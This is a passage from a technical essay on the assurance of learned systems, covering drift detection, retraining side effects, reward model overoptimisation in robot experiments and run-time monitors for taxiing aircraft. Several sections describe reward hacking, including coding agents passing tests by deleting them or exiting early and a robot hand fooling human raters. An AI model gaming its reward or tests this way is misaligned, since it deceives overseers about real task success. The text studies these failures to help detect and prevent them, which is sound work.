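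Adding an entry to a hash list with a fixed tolerance never stops an earlier entry from matching, but it can cause new false matches. Suppose each fingerprint has 64 bits and two fingerprints match if they differ in at most eight. If the fingerprints of unrelated images were independent and uniformly random, an innocent image would match a given entry about 2.8 times in ten billion. With a million entries, about one innocent upload in 3,600 would match something, and doubling the list would roughly double that rate. Real images are not random, so a platform has to measure the actual rate. It can also test each new entry against a large collection of permitted images before adding it.

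If the law changes, people may have to review many entries, but removing an entry affects only the uploads that matched it. A trained classifier doesn't store its decision about an image in any single weight, so developers can't delete that decision in the same way.

### Libraries of known threats

Military threat libraries also consist of separate entries, but an entry usually covers a range of signals. A radar warning receiver on an aircraft, for example, measures the frequency of incoming signals, the interval between pulses and other properties, and compares them with the ranges in the library. When an enemy introduces a new radar or changes an old one, analysts add or edit an entry.

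An edit to the library can affect how the system identifies other radars, but engineers can work out where. Suppose one entry covers 9.0 to 9.4 GHz with 800 to 1,000 microseconds between pulses, and a new one covers 9.3 to 9.6 GHz with 950 to 1,200 microseconds. A signal between 9.3 and 9.4 GHz with 950 to 1,000 microseconds between pulses fits both. The engineers need to decide which entry takes priority in that overlap, then test the overlap and the edges of the new entry. They don't need to retest every other radar in the library, as long as the matching software has not changed.

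The RAF board wanted a similar edit when it said Patriot's criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. But an update protects people only if it reaches the equipment, and nobody had loaded the Mode 1 identification codes into the battery that shot down the Tornado.

### What drift detectors can measure

A drift detector is a program that monitors a running classifier and raises an alarm when something appears to have changed. Many use newly labeled examples to track the error rate. A classifier with a 2% error rate would make an average of 20 errors in a sample of 1,000 posts, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A detector that allows three standard deviations above that average would raise an alarm at 34 errors. Other detectors add up small excesses over time or compare recent results with earlier ones.

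Labels often arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, notes that a company may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. Many companies therefore monitor the inputs or the model's scores instead. A common measure is the population stability index. The software divides the scores into ranges, and for each range with an old share p and a new share q, it adds

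(q − p) ln(q / p).

According to Solozobov, companies commonly treat an index above 0.2 as drift. In the earlier example, the share of posts flagged fell from 5.7% to 1.47% when violations became rarer. With just two ranges, flagged and not flagged, the index is about 0.06, which would not trigger an alarm even though precision had fallen from 83% to 32%. Finer ranges might give a higher index.

An alarm wouldn't show why the flag rate fell either. The classifier would also flag 1.47% of posts if 5% still violated the policy but users had changed their wording so much that it caught only about 10% of violations. Somebody has to read a sample of posts to find out whether there is less abuse or the classifier is missing most of it.

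If only the correct labels change, no monitor that works without labels can detect it. Such a monitor uses only the posts and the model's outputs, so if people write the same posts, its readings stay the same whatever the correct labels have become. Solozobov illustrated this with 1.37 million loans, changing the recorded outcomes but not the borrowers' details. The readings of all four monitors stayed exactly the same. This result was certain in advance, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

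Monitoring inputs can also cause false alarms. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test found a significant change, but none of the changes mattered in practice. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) compared several measures of drift with later changes in accuracy. The better measures had average correlations of only about 0.2 with those changes, and none was reliable for every family of malware.

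The detectors are also hard to test, because nobody knows exactly when drift began in real data. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled real records to remove any existing trend, then introduced a change at a known point. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a set window around the change. This allows a fair comparison of detectors, but the changes are artificial.

When violations are rare, noticing a drop in the detection rate takes many fresh labels. If 0.5% of posts violate the policy, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 15 violations. A fall in the detection rate from 95% to 85% would raise the expected number of misses from 0.75 to 2.25, too small a difference to notice reliably. With 20,000 labelled posts, the expected number would rise from 5 to 15. Checking only the posts the classifier flagged would take fewer labels, but it would reveal none of the misses.

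### Why retraining breaks cases that worked

The obvious response to drift is to retrain the model on recent examples. Training lowers only the average error, so the new version may get some cases wrong that the old one got right, even if it makes fewer mistakes overall. Researchers call these cases negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) reports that in many updates, the rate of negative flips was about as large as the gain in accuracy.

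Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 test posts from 95% to 96%. The same gain could come from correcting 100 errors and introducing none, or from correcting 400 and introducing 300 on posts that the platform used to handle correctly.

Ghiani and colleagues measured how often Android malware detectors begin to miss malware they previously caught after an update. They updated the detectors with three months of new apps at a time. When they trained a small neural network only on the newest apps, an average of 3.2% of malware samples went from caught to missed at each update. Retraining on all the data so far reduced this to 1.2%. For a simpler linear model, the average was 6.1% when trained only on the newest apps and 2.4% when retrained on all the data.

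They also added a penalty to the loss when the new model's outputs moved away from the old model's, with extra weight on examples the old model had classified correctly. This brought the neural network's rate down to 1.1% without keeping all the old data. However, staying close to the old model leaves the new one less freedom to adapt, and on a second dataset the share of malware caught fell from 84.9% to 81.3%.

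Changing a written threshold has much more predictable effects. If engineers raise the mine's trigger from 150 to 160 kg and the error budget stays at 5 kg, only loads between 145 and 165 kg can get a different result. Developers who retrain a classifier can't work out such a range in advance, but they can run both versions on stored posts and compare the results. In the example with 400 fixed and 300 broken posts, the versions disagree on 700. Reviewers need to label only those to find out whether the update helped, and they can see which kinds of post it broke. The comparison doesn't show how the update affects posts outside the stored set.

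### What to test again after an update

Once the weights change, developers need to renew most of their evidence about the model, including test results and proofs of local robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) warns that an update can remove robustness on individual inputs, just as it can turn correct answers into wrong ones. Developers also have to reset the cut-off, because a score of 0.8 from the new model may not mean what it did from the old one. Any monitor that uses the model's scores or activations needs new reference values too. A separate time limit or hash list doesn't need retesting if the update doesn't change it.

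Testing everything again takes time, but delaying an update leaves an ageing model in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree on the tests with it in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks for a plan that describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can update the device without a new application for each covered change, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

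The testing part of the plan sets pass marks before the maker has a new model to defend. FDA guidance recommends test data kept separate from training, generally from several sites that did not supply training data. The tests should cover the specifications the update is meant to improve and any others it might affect. If the new version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

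The maker should also compare each new version with both the previous one and the original. If the rules allow an update to lose up to half a percentage point of accuracy, ten updates in a row could each pass when compared with the previous version, yet together lose five points, which a comparison with the original would reveal.

A content platform could adopt the same procedure for routine retraining and add a limit on negative flips for the most serious kinds of violation. The procedure would work less well for a change in content policy. The FDA requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, and a platform that redefines hate speech has changed what its classifier is for. Some of the old verdicts should now change, and until people have decided which ones, developers can't use agreement with the original model as a test.

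## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

Slang, new malware and revised policies change a model's inputs or labels from outside. When developers train a policy on a reward model's scores, the training itself shifts the reward model's inputs towards whatever that model scores highly, including outputs it overrates.

Suppose a reward model scores answers accurately except for one in 1,000, which it scores far too highly. This hardly matters if people use it to rank a few answers, but it can matter in best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and software returns the one with the highest score. With 16 answers, the chance that at least one is overscored is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%. With 1,000 answers, it is about 63%, and the software will nearly always return an overscored answer if there is one. The reward model then overscores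 only 0.1% of the answers the language model writes, but about 63% of the answers users receive.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so a kind of answer that was once too rare to turn up in testing can become common.

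Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains that scoring errors do harm when they favour bad answers that the policy can produce. Wahi also cites a case in which revising the prompt, without changing any weights, raised the share of answers that passed an automated judge's check on reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The share rose because the answers now used vocabulary the judge rewarded. The system was no more precise at identifying defects, which was its task.

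### How much each outcome grows

Developers often limit how far training can move a policy from its starting point. A common measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, it takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages the results. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β makes moving away more costly. The policy that does this best has an exact form:

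new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward for an answer or an action. Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The drawer task shows how this works. The starting rates below come from Luo and colleagues' experiment, but the rewards are invented, and β is 0.25.

| Outcome | Old probability | Reward | e^(r/β) | Old probability × e^(r/β) | New probability |
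|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.70 | 16.4 | 2.83 | 45% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.65 | 13.5 | 1.90 | 30% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.53 | 24% |

Wrong-drawer failures have more than doubled, even though the reward model correctly scored them below successes. They became more common because they mostly replaced failures that scored much lower. When β is large, the policy moves only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the starting policy's overall average, which is about 0.35 here.

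With a smaller β, small differences in reward matter more. At β = 0.02, successes would reach 94% and wrong-drawer failures would fall to 6%. But suppose the reward model scored the wrong drawer slightly higher than success, at 0.70 compared with 0.65. At β = 0.25, the success rate would still rise from 17% to 38%, and a developer who saw only this result would have good reason to keep training. At β = 0.02, however, the success rate would fall to 9%, and the robot would open the wrong drawer 91% of the time.

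### A measured reward and a learned one

Luo and colleagues compared both kinds of reward under the same training. Their starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a reward model. It opened the middle drawer by at least 54 mm in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, and in 14.1% it failed while pulling the upper drawer further open.

They then trained copies of this policy on different rewards, using 5,040 attempts for each training run. One reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success, based on video frames. Another was the simulator's reading of how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 mm and capped at 1. These are the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

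| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success estimate | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Measured drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

The measured reward raised success at least as much as Robometer did, and its effect on wrong-drawer failures was within the margin of error. All five Robometer runs increased both success and wrong-drawer failures. Three more runs with each reward gave the same pattern, and a gap in wrong-drawer failures as large as the one between the two sets of eight runs would arise by chance about 2 times in 10,000. The task, starting policy and training method were the same in every run, so the reward must have caused the difference.

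In a separate set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that 73% of successes passed the recipe's 0.6 limit for stopping an attempt, but so did 89% of wrong-drawer failures.

The measured reward has a gap too, because it ignores the upper drawer, so an attempt that opens both drawers receives the full reward. Across the eight runs, such attempts became 3.7 percentage points more common with the measured reward and 5.1 points more common with Robometer. The experiment also favours the measured reward in one respect, because the researchers defined success by the same 54 mm reading they used for training.

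### Why Robometer looked accurate

Robometer passed the check a developer would normally run before using a reward model. Its AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-drawer failures alone, it was 0.539, barely better than chance.

The overall figure is a weighted average. The 512 attempts included 88 successes, 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 other failures, most of which had achieved little. AUROC compares every success with every failure, so each kind of failure counts in proportion to its number:

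(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. More attempts of the same kind would only have given a more precise estimate of this misleading average, as with rare vehicle types in a large test set.

Training also changes the weights in this average. After training on Robometer, about a third of the failures involved the wrong drawer, up from a sixth. If the two separate AUROCs stayed the same, the overall AUROC would drop to about 0.78 without any change in the reward model.

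To find out what Robometer's scores depended on, the team rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The scores evidently depended on whether the instruction was to open a drawer or pick up a cup, but little on which drawer it named.

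### A prediction before training

The reweighting formula suggests a check that developers can run before training the policy. They let the starting policy make some attempts, label the outcomes and score each attempt with the reward model. If a type of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.32 for all attempts, so the check flags them.

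Luo and colleagues tested the idea on a second task, stacking a bright red cube on a wooden block with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose between the cubes largely by their position. Each additional wrong stack therefore replaced a correct one, so the relevant comparison was between wrong and correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there.

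The team correctly predicted whether wrong stacks would increase in each of three arrangements. They expected an increase with a nearly red decoy in the second position, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. They expected no increase with the two cubes swapped, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. The third arrangement returned the red cube to the first position, but half of the training used a blue decoy, which Robometer distinguished from the red cube much more easily. Averaged over both decoys, Robometer's scores favoured the first position, and wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

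The check was correct in all nine studies where the team applied it, and the team made seven of the predictions before training. It required 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

The formula predicted the direction of a change better than its size. For Robometer, it predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 percentage points, and they rose by an average of 10.2 across the eight runs. For a reward from a classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels, it predicted that success would rise by 33 points, and it rose by 16. The formula only redistributes probability among things the starting policy already does, whereas training can produce new behaviour, so the check would give no warning of a trick that the starting policy never performed. The check also depends on somebody thinking to label "wrong drawer" as a category.

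### On a real robot, and a repair

The team then ran the trained policies on a physical robot arm without further training, counting a trial as a success if the arm opened the middle drawer by at least 6 cm. In 120 trials each, the starting policy succeeded 10.8% of the time and pulled the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on Robometer succeeded 17.5% and pulled the wrong drawer 24.2%, and those trained on the measured reward succeeded 20.0% and pulled the wrong drawer 10.0%. The two rewards differed by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the effect carried over to hardware, but its size there is uncertain.

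Luo and colleagues repaired the reward without retraining Robometer. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-rendered the video and gave it to Robometer. If an attempt had pulled the upper drawer by mistake, the new video showed that drawer in its starting position. The average score for wrong-drawer failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

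Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the measured reward. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer failures came to 10.8%. When the team redrew the frames without moving the objects back, the failures increased as before, so the improvement came from moving the objects back.

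The repair requires exact object positions, which Robometer was meant to make unnecessary. Someone must also identify which objects the instruction names. Engineers had gone back to specifying part of the target concept by hand, with a rule that moving any other object should earn no credit.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In the drawer experiment, the success rate rose along with the failures. A more familiar pattern is reward overoptimisation, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its real quality first improves and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the classic measurements. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They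 then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at d = a/b. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers proposed this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

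Random noise in the scores would not by itself cause the decline. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the score is then a gain in quality, so quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must have some other pattern, such as favouring a particular kind of bad answer.

A KL penalty did not correct the reward either. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, policies at the same distance from the initial policy had the same gold score with or without the penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Luo and colleagues likewise found that wrong-drawer failures increased with distance at every stage they checked.

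The robot experiments also showed the classic decline in task success in a second set-up, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that steered an otherwise frozen controller. Training made the policy favour the highest-scoring sequences. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

More comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise against, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the largest possible gain in true quality is roughly

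σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM))),

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving further from the starting policy can't raise this limit. If p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million only doubles the useful distance and raises the largest gain by about 40%.

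Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. With their smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is much stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for this exact curve. Collecting human feedback on the policy's new answers also helps, but each further round of retraining brings a smaller benefit, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

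### Written criteria with a learned judge

Many developers now give a language model a list of written criteria, called a rubric, and ask it to judge which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A learned model still interprets the rubric, as it would a written content policy.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way on medical questions. Every 20 training steps, two judges scored its answers to a separate set of questions. One was the model that supplied the training reward, and the other was a stronger model that cost about 20 times as much. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

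The stronger judge is also a learned model, so its scores can be wrong. A constant bias would not make the scores fall during training, but a bias that grew as the answers changed could produce a false decline. The answers themselves suggest that the decline was real. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure but added little content. Every late answer to a science question ran to the maximum length.

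Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies a single criterion then earns no reward whenever that criterion is missing. Leaving out half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. But the method slowed the decline without removing its cause, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

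### Hand-written rewards fail too

Policies have a long record of exploiting rewards that people wrote by hand, so the drawer results do not establish that a physical measurement is a safe reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, many of them from the researchers involved.

The best-known example involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect finishing the race. The trained boat instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished, but scored 20% higher than human players on average.

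In StarCraft II, the designers rewarded a team of simulated soldiers for damaging the enemy's shields. Some enemies' shields regrow, so the team learned to let them recover and damage them again instead of winning. In another experiment, an evolutionary program arranged circuit parts and was rewarded for producing an electrical signal that oscillated at 25 kHz. The best circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals looked steady over the two milliseconds that the test measured.

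Software tests are a current example. Developers train coding agents by rewarding them when hidden tests pass. Passing is an exact condition, but it only approximates a correct repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists known ways for an agent to pass without writing a correct repair, such as deleting tests, writing code that handles only the tested inputs, or exiting early with a success status. It investigates another, in which the agent recovers the real repair from its copy of the project.

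The problem also arises when people do the judging. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

### Finding and repairing the fault

People usually discover a fault in either kind of reward by watching what the policy does, because the fault doesn't show in the score. In some early StarCraft runs, the researchers took rising rewards as progress until they watched the battles. The policy had learned to make its soldiers run out of the area where it controlled them, and the game's own capable software then fought for them.

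A fault is much easier to explain when the reward is written. Anyone who sees the boat circling can trace it to the points for targets that reappear, and could have worked out the danger on paper. If a normal race takes 100 seconds and earns 1,000 points, and three targets worth 60 points together reappear every five seconds, then circling for 100 seconds earns 1,200. Robometer has no such term to examine. To show that it made little use of the drawer's name, Luo and colleagues had to rescore 3,584 attempts under altered instructions, and they still don't know how the weights produce that result. They suggest adding training examples in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

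A written reward is also easier to correct. One hobbyist rewarded a policy for reaching new screens in *Pokémon Red*, but it stayed near animated flowers and water that kept producing slightly different images. The hobbyist solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new. The StarCraft designers changed what happened at the edge of the controlled area, but they found that after one loophole is removed, the policy may learn to exploit another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this manual process slow and ad hoc, and proposes using people's preferences to correct a written reward.

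A sensible-looking correction to the reward can also make the policy worse. Luo and colleagues tried a written rule that cancelled Robometer's reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved more than 1 mm. After training with this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot often nudged another drawer while opening the right one, and 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes broke the rule. An engineer can count these violations from the recorded drawer positions before any training.

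However, developers can't always choose a written reward. In the dungeon game NetHack, a program can easily detect that a player has won, but winning is so rare that a policy would learn almost nothing from this reward. Developers therefore use the game's score, but many high-scoring policies have stayed on the early levels killing monsters. A helpful medical answer has no final condition that a program could detect.

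In such cases, developers need, throughout training, a second judgment of quality that does not feed into the reward. The stronger judge in the rubric experiment would have let them stop near step 240. But they would then be choosing the policy that the stronger judge scored highest out of 30 saved ones. This is again best-of-n selection, and it can exploit that judge's mistakes.

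## Limiting the system around the learned part

Using a stronger judge to catch a reward model's mistakes adds a second learned model to check. Engineers can instead leave the learned model unverified and restrict what the rest of the system can do with its output. This is easiest when the harm they want to prevent can be described in terms of distance, speed or time. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that has to keep to its lane. A lane is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, but staying between the lane's edges is an ordinary requirement about the car's position.

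*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this shift from the model to the whole system for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models. It argues that a model's good benchmark score does not show that the system around it stays within its limits or fails safely.

### A monitor and a fallback

In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the system while it operates and intervenes when necessary. A common design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. It has three parts:

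- A complex component, such as a trained network, controls the machine in normal operation. Nobody has verified it.
- A simple fallback, such as "brake to a stop", can take over at any time. Engineers have verified it.
- A monitor measures the state of the machine and switches to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent harm.

Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line. In this invented example, the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 1 metre per second and takes 3 seconds to stop. The monitor reads a position sensor every half second, and the sensor can be off by up to 1 m. The engineers subtract the sensor error, the drift before the next reading and the drift while stopping:

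8 − 1 − 0.5 − 3 = 3.5 m.

If the monitor orders a stop whenever the reading exceeds 3.5 m, the aircraft stays within 8 m of the line, whatever the network does. The calculation, which works like the mine's error budget, uses no facts about the network, so it remains valid after retraining, in fog, or with tampered training data, as long as the sensor and brakes stay within their limits.

The monitor will sometimes stop an aircraft that was in no danger. At half the speed, the drift rate and the stopping time both halve, and the threshold rises to 8 − 1 − 0.25 − 0.75 = 6 m. Slowing down first can therefore avoid some unnecessary stops.

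A good switching rule is usually harder to find. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the rule depends on knowing the states from which the fallback can recover. On a taxiway, these are roughly a range of positions, but for a drone in flight they also depend on its speed, tilt and rotation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial, also covers a design that gradually adjusts the controller's commands instead of switching to a fallback.

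Researchers have tried run-time assurance on real machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that run-time assurance handled unsafe behaviour by networks in an inverted pendulum and a small rover. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of small drones in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot.

### Stopping a badly trained network

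*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a taxiing demonstration by the aerospace company Collins. A network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line using GPS, a conventional line-detecting program and measured acceleration. The system used whichever monitor's estimate was most trustworthy at the time, and commanded the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt.

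To provoke mistakes, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. They also trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times, a monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The design also included a detector for inputs unlike the training data, but used it only to help decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or halting.

Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They could in this case because GPS and other instruments can measure an aircraft's position, but no instrument measures whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy or a post is hateful.

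### How wrong the network may be

Some systems have no independent sensor, so the controller has to act on the network's estimate. Engineers can still work out how wrong the estimate may be before the system becomes unsafe. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls a written limit on this error a perception contract.

Let x be the aircraft's true distance from the centre line in metres, negative to the left and positive to the right. The network estimates it as x + v, where v is the error. Suppose that once a second the controller steers back by half the estimated distance, and that wind moves the aircraft by an amount w of up to 1 m either way. The next position is

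x − (x + v)/2 + w = x/2 − v/2 + w.

This is at most |x|/2 + |v|/2 + 1 metres from the line. An aircraft that is within 8 m of the line will therefore still be within 8 m a second later if

|v| ≤ 14 − |x|.

If the network's error stays within a set limit every second, the aircraft never leaves the taxiway. The limit is 14 m when the aircraft is on the centre line, but only 6 m at the edge. Astorga and colleagues likewise note that a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate larger errors than one at the edge.

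Assume-guarantee reasoning splits the argument that the whole system is safe into two parts. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe if the network satisfies the contract, and they separately have to show that the network does satisfy it.

The proof about the rest of the system can use established methods for control software. But nobody can prove that the network satisfies the contract, because the proof would need a formal description of which images go with which true positions. Astorga and colleagues propose extensive testing instead. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, add that such a contract can't simply serve as an alarm during operation, because checking it requires knowing the true position.

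### A proof that assumes the worst

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA, Carnegie Mellon and Boeing found a limit that a monitor can check without knowing an aircraft's true position. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They required the aircraft to always stay within 8 m of the line and point within 35 degrees of its direction.

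A 99-state model of the controller and aircraft divided distance and heading into three bands each and allowed the network to give any output at any time. A program then analysed the model to find every sequence of network outputs that would keep the aircraft safe, which produced a monitor with only seven states.

Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, but the network wrongly reports that it is on the left. The controller turns right, which in this coarse model moves the aircraft to the right-hand band, pointing right. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed 35 degrees. The monitor therefore accepts only a network output that makes the controller turn left, and aborts on any other.

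This proof covers every network, even one with random outputs, but it depends on a model of the aircraft in which every command has exactly the expected effect. The monitor doesn't need a position sensor because, in that model, the starting point and the commands determine where the aircraft is, which might not be true on a slippery taxiway.

The proof also counts an abort as safe. With TaxiNet's measured error rates, the calculated chance of an abort approaches 100% as the journey gets longer. Within the model, a more accurate network slows that increase, which makes the system more useful but no safer.

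### Using measured error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the worst-case assumption with error rates from 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. TaxiNet put the heading in the correct band for 70% of them. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified the heading correctly 67.5% of the time and as left 30.4% of the time. A program can use such rates to calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway within a given number of steps.

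The team also added a guard, a set of rules about the network's activations meant to catch images the network would misjudge. The guard passed 9,125 images, and the network estimated heading correctly on 76% of them. The published counts imply that the guard rejected 1,143 wrong heading estimates and 840 correct ones, and let 2,190 wrong ones through. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive rejections. The calculation treats those pictures as independent, but a dirty lens could spoil all of them.

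The analysis assumes that the mix of images stays the same. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that heading accuracy was 91.25% on the bright images but 53.87% on the dark ones. They then calculated the highest probability of straying too far from the centre line over 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that the aircraft started centred and straight:

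| Images behind the error rates | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright | 3.0% |
| Dark | 55.1% |
| Both, pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is about ten times the correct one for a bright day and little more than half the correct one for the dark. Every row uses the same proof method, so the difference comes entirely from the evidence about the network.

### Evidence for an error limit

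A perception contract needs a limit that errors rarely exceed, and conformal prediction is one way to set it. Engineers measure the network's error on, say, 999 images with known positions and sort the errors from smallest to largest. The error on a new image from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in that order, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th.

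A limit that holds for a single estimate is not enough for a system that makes many. To be 99% sure that 100 estimates in a row stay within the limit, the simplest method requires 99.99% confidence in each one. That takes at least 9,999 measured errors and may give a limit too loose to be useful. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gets tighter results by setting separate limits for different states of the system. For example, a camera may blur more at high speed. The paper then uses these limits in a proof about how the system moves.

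In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position. The network outputs a set of positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the system allows a command only if it is safe enough for every position in the set. If the set includes both the centre and the right-hand edge, the system is likely to rule out a right turn. Sometimes no command qualifies, and the aircraft has to stop or return control to a pilot.

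Small risks also add up over many commands. Scarbro and colleagues proved an upper limit on the total risk for the simpler case in which the system always knows its true position. If each command is allowed a risk of up to 0.1%, the limit after 1,000 commands is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

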